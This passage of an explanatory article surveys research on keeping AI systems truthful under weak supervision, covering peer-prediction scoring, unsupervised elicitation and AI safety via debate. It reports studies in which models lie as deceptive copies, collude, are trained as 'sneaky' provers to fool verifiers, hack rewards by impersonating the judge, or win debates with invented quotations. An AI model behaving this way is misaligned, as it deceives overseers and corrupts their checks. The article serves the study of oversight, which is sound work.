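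With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so the correlation between score and correctness was negative. The researchers point out that correlations with a yes-or-no variable are always lower, but that effect can't make a correlation negative. It also explains little of the shortfall, because a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of 0.80 if scores were normally distributed and half the answers were right.

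The researchers advise developers to choose an expert by trying several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it assumes that the best expert on those questions is also the best on questions nobody can check.

Scores track accuracy better in some subjects when both are averaged by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Even the high correlations show only that scores are higher where models do well, not that the score picks the right answer to a given question.

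In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of one model answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of them, depending on the models. Small experts did not have a consistent advantage here. A 7B expert scoring a 1.5B model did about as well (81%) as a 0.36B expert scoring a 3B model (80%).

The theorem can't explain success in these two-model tests. By Bayes' rule,

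$$\frac{\Pr(A_t \mid A_s)}{\Pr(A_t)} = \frac{\Pr(A_s \mid A_t)}{\Pr(A_s)},$$

so an expert with consistent probabilities would give the two copies exactly the same score for predicting each other. Any difference must come from inconsistencies in the expert's predictions, which may be why the results vary so much between experts.

### When several models lie

The theorems cover one liar among honest peers. Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive copies among four Llama models. With a 7B expert, the honest copies scored higher than the deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. False answers can also help predict other false answers, and when three models lie, each liar has two other liars to predict while the honest model has no honest peer.

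A 0.36B expert did better. Honest copies still scored higher than deceptive ones when half of the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were. A copy that switched to deception while the others stayed the same also lost points on average, however many of the others were deceptive. That is closer to what the theorem guarantees, but it wouldn't stop several models from switching together. The researchers consider protection against collusion an open problem.

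### Does training find the honest equilibrium?

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, learners may not reach it. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied *no-regret* learners, for whom no single fixed strategy would have earned noticeably more in the long run. They proved that under any scheme whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, two such learners may never settle on honesty, because they can follow a pattern that ignores the tasks.

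In one version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, a reviewer gains a point for matching a colleague's current verdict and loses one for matching the colleague's previous verdict. The honest reviewers in the earlier example still average 0.30 points, but two reviewers who both report "good, bad, good, bad" earn a full point for every verdict after the first.

The result is better for a narrower family of learners, which choose strategies according to the rewards each strategy has accumulated. Under a further condition on how firmly they favour the most successful strategy, two such learners making yes-or-no judgments will eventually either both report honestly or both reverse every verdict. Once honesty has earned more, the learners use it more, which makes it earn more still. Reversal can reinforce itself in the same way. The theorem counts both outcomes as truthful because the scheme provides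 no way to distinguish them, but a developer would care a great deal which one occurred.

Language models' existing habits may favour honesty. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in its proof. Several models judge whether an answer is correct and receive the determinant payment for their verdicts. The proof shows that learning converges to an honest equilibrium, but it keeps every model's behaviour close to a reference policy, such as honest reporting. It therefore applies more to keeping a nearly honest model honest than to reforming a deceptive one. The method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over earlier methods on several sets of questions. However, the model that writes the answers is rewarded for agreeing with the judges' majority, so it can learn any mistake that most of them share.

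### Models that make the same mistakes

Honest models may agree on something false. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model that solves a tricky problem can often foresee other models' mistakes, so its answer should still help the expert. Their slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* use a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The small circle turns four times, though the tempting answer is three.

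Suppose 80% of models say three. If a source says three, the expert gives another model a 90% chance of also saying three. If the source says four, the expert lowers this to 40%. A source that believes the answer is four then expects to score 0.38 nats per target for saying four and −0.37 for saying three, so honesty has the higher expected score, as the theorem requires.

But if three of the four models answer "three" to this question, the one correct answer scores −2.1 in total and each wrong answer scores −0.5. Training that favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest would then teach the model to answer "three". The theorem compares answers that the same model could give, while the training method compares answers from different models.

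How often this happens depends on how similar the models' mistakes are, and the evidence suggests they are very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always match the correct answer.

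Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Even without colluding, models can agree because of what they share from training rather than because their answer is true, much as the graders in an earlier section could agree by relying on essay length.

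Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

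If each model accepts 30% of false claims, both would accept 9% if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 16.6%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 14.5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a drop in correlation of this size when they paired models from different families and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. When they used the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

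An evaluator can catch some shared errors without knowing the truth by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. But the evaluator will miss the error if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

Another approach is to reward only information beyond what a known, shared source already provides. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* does this for human annotators who may be copying from a language model. It measures how much their answers agree after accounting for labels produced by the employer's own language models. A developer could likewise discount answers that a weak model would also give, but this wouldn't remove an error that only strong models share.

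### Training models on one another's answers

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a peer-prediction score differently, to set how much a model trains on its own answer. Three small models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the method treats the last answer as the group's. Each earlier model gets a score $r$ for how much its own answer raises the probability that model gives to the group's answer. The model trains on its own answer with weight $1/(1+e^{r/3})$, which falls as the score rises, from 0.88 at a score of −6 to 0.12 at a score of 6.

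The published formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer is least informative about the group's, although the stated aim is to change a model most when it disagrees with the group. Because the score doesn't reward a model for being informative, the guarantees for peer prediction don't apply. Only the last model in the order trains directly on the group's answer, although the order changes on each pass through the data.

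Averaged over three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 85.8% to 90.2%, whereas ordinary training on its own answers left it at 83.2%. For Gemma-2-2B on the same set, the two methods differed by only 0.2 points, far less than the variation between runs. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The gains tended to level off after a few passes.

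Feng and colleagues also offer a convergence theorem. It gives each model an ability $s_i$ and the group's answer a strength $v$, all between 0 and 1, and assumes that

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \beta\,(1-v)\max_i s_i, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

If at least one model has some ability, $v$ keeps rising until it reaches 1, and under the theorem every model catches up with it. Taken literally, this means that a group of models that can solve some problems will eventually solve all problems. But in the main experiments, the best average score on the MATH-500 problems was about 35%. The equations don't account for models that agree on a wrong answer.

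### Labels that predict one another

A single model's judgments can also serve as one another's peers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims and search for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. For claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the method maximises

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}) - (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

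where $P$ comes from a pretrained model and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It accepts every change that raises the total and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it to escape from a bad start. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

Without the second term, the method can give every claim the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless. This almost always happened on comparisons of chatbot answers. A simple rule that two answers can't each be better than the other prevents it.

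The results were close to those from correct labels. Accuracy was 77.0% on checking mathematical solutions, against 78.1% with correct labels, and 90.9% on spotting common misconceptions, against 92.0%. On choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the method scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for training on individual people's labels. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison doesn't rule out errors that the models share.

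The method finds a concept that the model already has, which may not be the one the developer wants. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Such methods look for the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model, so they succeed when that model is already a good guide to the data. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* finds that much simpler methods recover most of the benefit with about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels improve a model more than its own labels do, probably because a larger training run also teaches it something new.

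Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions under which this family of methods fails. They tested a method that needs less compute than the original search and produces labels of similar accuracy, but they didn't test the search itself. Adding a line in which a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When 99% or more of the training examples were harmless computer commands, the methods that were given no correct labels were poor at recognising malicious ones.

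The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct labels. A developer who uses such a method because nobody knows the right answers may get consistent, high-confidence labels that are wrong, and nothing in the training data would reveal the errors.

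## Does debate make lying costly for an AI system?

Debate rewards a model for exposing other models' mistakes, whereas peer prediction can reward it for making the same ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so a system that lies loses if its opponent can expose the lie. The judge can be much less capable than the debaters, just as a novice who can't choose a good move in the board game Go can still count the score at the end. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting.

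### How a debate narrows a lie to one step

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but can't do the whole count. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

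| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Settling a count takes four rounds for numbers up to 16 and 30 rounds for numbers up to a billion.

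Irving and colleagues proved that debate can work for any problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some power of the question's length, though it may need exponentially many steps. For each such problem there is a judge, limited to quick calculations, under whom perfect play gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard fact, that the answer to such a question $q$ is yes exactly when

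$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots),$$

where $H$ is a quick check. Read as a game, the formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the check comes out in her favour. If the answer is no, Bob can always force the opposite result.

The theorem assumes that the judge gets the final check right and that both debaters play perfectly. Bob has to know the true counts to pick the correct half each time, but no known method can count all the primes below a number with hundreds of digits in a reasonable time.

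### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For reasoning with $T$ steps, the honest side's work grows as $T \log T$, while the number of human judgments stays constant. This version also allows cross-examination, in which the participants question copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another.

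Human judgments vary, so a second theorem lets the debaters argue about probabilities. In an example about caffeine and learning research, Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the evaluator asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close to three quarters. Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the theorem requires a limit on their combined effect. If each judgment's probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final conclusion may change by at most $K\delta$. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgments needed grows as $K^2$.

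The main restriction is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person with enough time could check in full. In the prime-counting debate, she never had to list all the primes.

### Flaws that neither side can find

If Alice doesn't have to write everything out, she can make a false argument without knowing where the error is. Suppose she claims that a number is prime, though it is the product of two enormous primes. Bob can quickly show that it isn't prime with the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. She is wrong about exactly one range, but finding it would help to factor the number, which neither debater can do, so Bob has to guess. If Alice divides the range he picks into ten again each time, the chance that he has picked the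 right range in all of the first six rounds is one in a million.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 and which arose in earlier debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by having Bob, the *estimator*, give probabilities for Alice's claims instead of looking for the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, chooses which claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses them if she is wrong. Bob's own later probabilities determine whether she is right in the early rounds, and human judgment determines it in the last.

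In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This implies that the number isn't prime. Alice can't gain by disputing any of these probabilities, because she knows no better than Bob where the factor lies.

The protocol requires Alice's arguments to be *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of changing from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If the conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, $\rho$ is 10. If it requires only that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, then a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, must change to overturn it, so $\rho$ is 4. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could reject a true conclusion by slightly understating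 many probabilities, and Alice would gain very little by correcting any one of them.

If Alice knows the answer to every claim and her argument is stable, her average reward over $d$ levels of claims is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. Against any strategy of Alice's, there is also a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

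The second result holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable, but only on average over many questions. Bob's strategy may also take far more work than hers. If she divides each claim into $q$ parts, the limit on his work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, about a billion for ten parts, and making $\eta$ smaller raises the limit further. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of its authors, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

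*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice states which of her supporting claims are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a claim at random, without needing to know which is false. If Alice's conclusion is false, the probabilities he uses give him at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false claim.

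Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and checking one at random exposes a false claim about a quarter of the time. If she claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false claim could overturn the conclusion, so the protocol would reject her argument as too sensitive. With three levels of such claims, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$. About 290 debates, each ending in one human judgment, expose it with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would take nearly a million judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that can only query human judgment, without knowing how it works, needs at least roughly $\rho^d$ judgments.

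Under a sensitivity limit of 4, this protocol rejects Alice's argument from ten ranges whether or not her number is prime. An honest Alice would need a less sensitive argument. A prime passes the Miller–Rabin test with every base (a number chosen to run the test), while an odd composite number fails with at least three quarters of them. Alice can claim that every base passes and let her conclusion depend on whether most do. Then $\rho$ is about 2, and a random check exposes a lie at least three times in four. But for some true conclusions, Alice may know only arguments in which every step is essential, and she will lose despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and saving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

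### Training a model to be easy to check

A developer can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small *verifier* learned to predict which solutions were correct. Training rewarded a larger *prover* for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The sneaky role deliberately rewards lying so that the verifier can learn from convincing lies.

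Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions and always makes the best response to the verifier, the two are at equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always right and always believed, and no wrong solution passes. Real models don't meet these conditions, but training still made the verifier harder to fool and helped people with limited time judge the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. However, people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so training also made that prover better at deceiving them.

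Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy. Training for correctness alone gave the most accurate answers, but people found the solutions hard to evaluate. The starting model wrote more legible solutions but got fewer right. Prover-verifier training kept solutions legible, and its accuracy fell between the two. Later rounds narrowed the accuracy gap with correctness-only training but didn't close it. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a checkable form.

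### Does debate help weaker judges?

Early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't read the story they were asked about, while a study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller gains when judges could see all the material. Part of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge. Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the adviser often had to defend a wrong answer. In some of this work, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

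*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, and the adviser defended its own answer. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree. The table shows the resulting change in macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally.

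| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version that adds mathematics problems, says that the judge must be above a minimum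 level of ability for debate to help. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. These experiments show that criticism can inform a judge, but they don't test a contest that one side must lose, because the critic was free to agree.

Debate may help people more than it helps weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, and 507 people served as judges across five experiments. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started at different levels, and with fewer than 100 judges in each, chance could explain the 9-point difference at the end. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%,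 but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

A skilled debater could also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges explained their verdicts in 196 debates where one debater used a biased argument, and they sided with that debater 62% of the time. One alternative is for the two advisers to resolve their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones.

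### What happens when models train to win

A judge's accuracy on fixed debates doesn't show whether training a model to win them makes it more truthful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge alone decided the reward. In the other, the model played both solver and critic, and the critic earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

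With the judge alone, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included them. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as without it. This also happened with the judge alone, so even a fallible judge can discourage that kind of lying, at least until the model learns to exploit the judge.

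The critic, however, sometimes won by lying. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the verdicts more accurate, though the solver also began to use capital letters and accusations. Even with the normal judge, a critic with no length limit soon won almost every debate, so the researchers imposed one. They think exploiting the judge is the default result of debate training without such limits. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

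Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by selecting the most successful of several answers. On programming tasks, selecting the answers the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques didn't clearly help further, so the benefit may come more from having a critic than from training it to win. The main results cover only 28 questions.

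Prover-estimator debate has done worse in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with a billion parameters to debate questions about long passages, and the models settled on uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training. They also departed from the theory by training the estimator on a stronger model's verdicts about individual claims, and larger models might do better.

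### When does a lie lose?

The protocol of Li and colleagues shows how much a lie costs when the judge is fallible. Let $c$ be the chance that a debate about a false answer ends on a false claim, and suppose the judge gets any final claim wrong with probability $e$. An honest Alice loses with probability $e$, and a dishonest one with probability

$$c(1-e) + (1-c)e = e + c(1-2e).$$

If the judge is wrong less than half the time, lying still raises the chance of losing. With $c = 1/64$ and $e = 1\%$, an honest Alice loses 1% of debates and a dishonest one 2.5%. An honest Alice would lose at least one of 290 debates about 95% of the time, so the evaluator can't treat a single defeat as proof of a lie and has to compare her loss rate with the 1% expected from an honest Alice. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If Alice can steer the debate toward false claims that the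 judge reliably believes, lying may not raise her chance of losing.

For debate to discourage lying, Alice must also be able to find the honest answer. In a single debate with a perfect judge, she might lose only 1/64 of the value of a win by lying. If the effort of finding the true answer outweighs that loss, she does better to make up an answer. Repeating the debate increases the penalty for lying, but it doesn't help if Alice can't find the true answer or a stable argument for it.

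Under the scores based on mutual information, garbling a report removes information and so lowers the expected score, even if nobody can identify what was distorted. In a debate, a false answer lowers Alice's score only if the judge rejects it. Otherwise she wins, and the user relies on a wrong answer. A debate may also leave other kinds of dishonesty unpunished. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was right, so a solver could reach the right answer by false reasoning and still deserve to win.

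Irving and colleagues expected that a trained system could give its answer without a debate. With no opponent to expose a lie, the user would depend on the system staying as honest as it was in training. In doubly-efficient debate, the second system keeps checking after training, and the user trusts an answer only if that system raises no objection.
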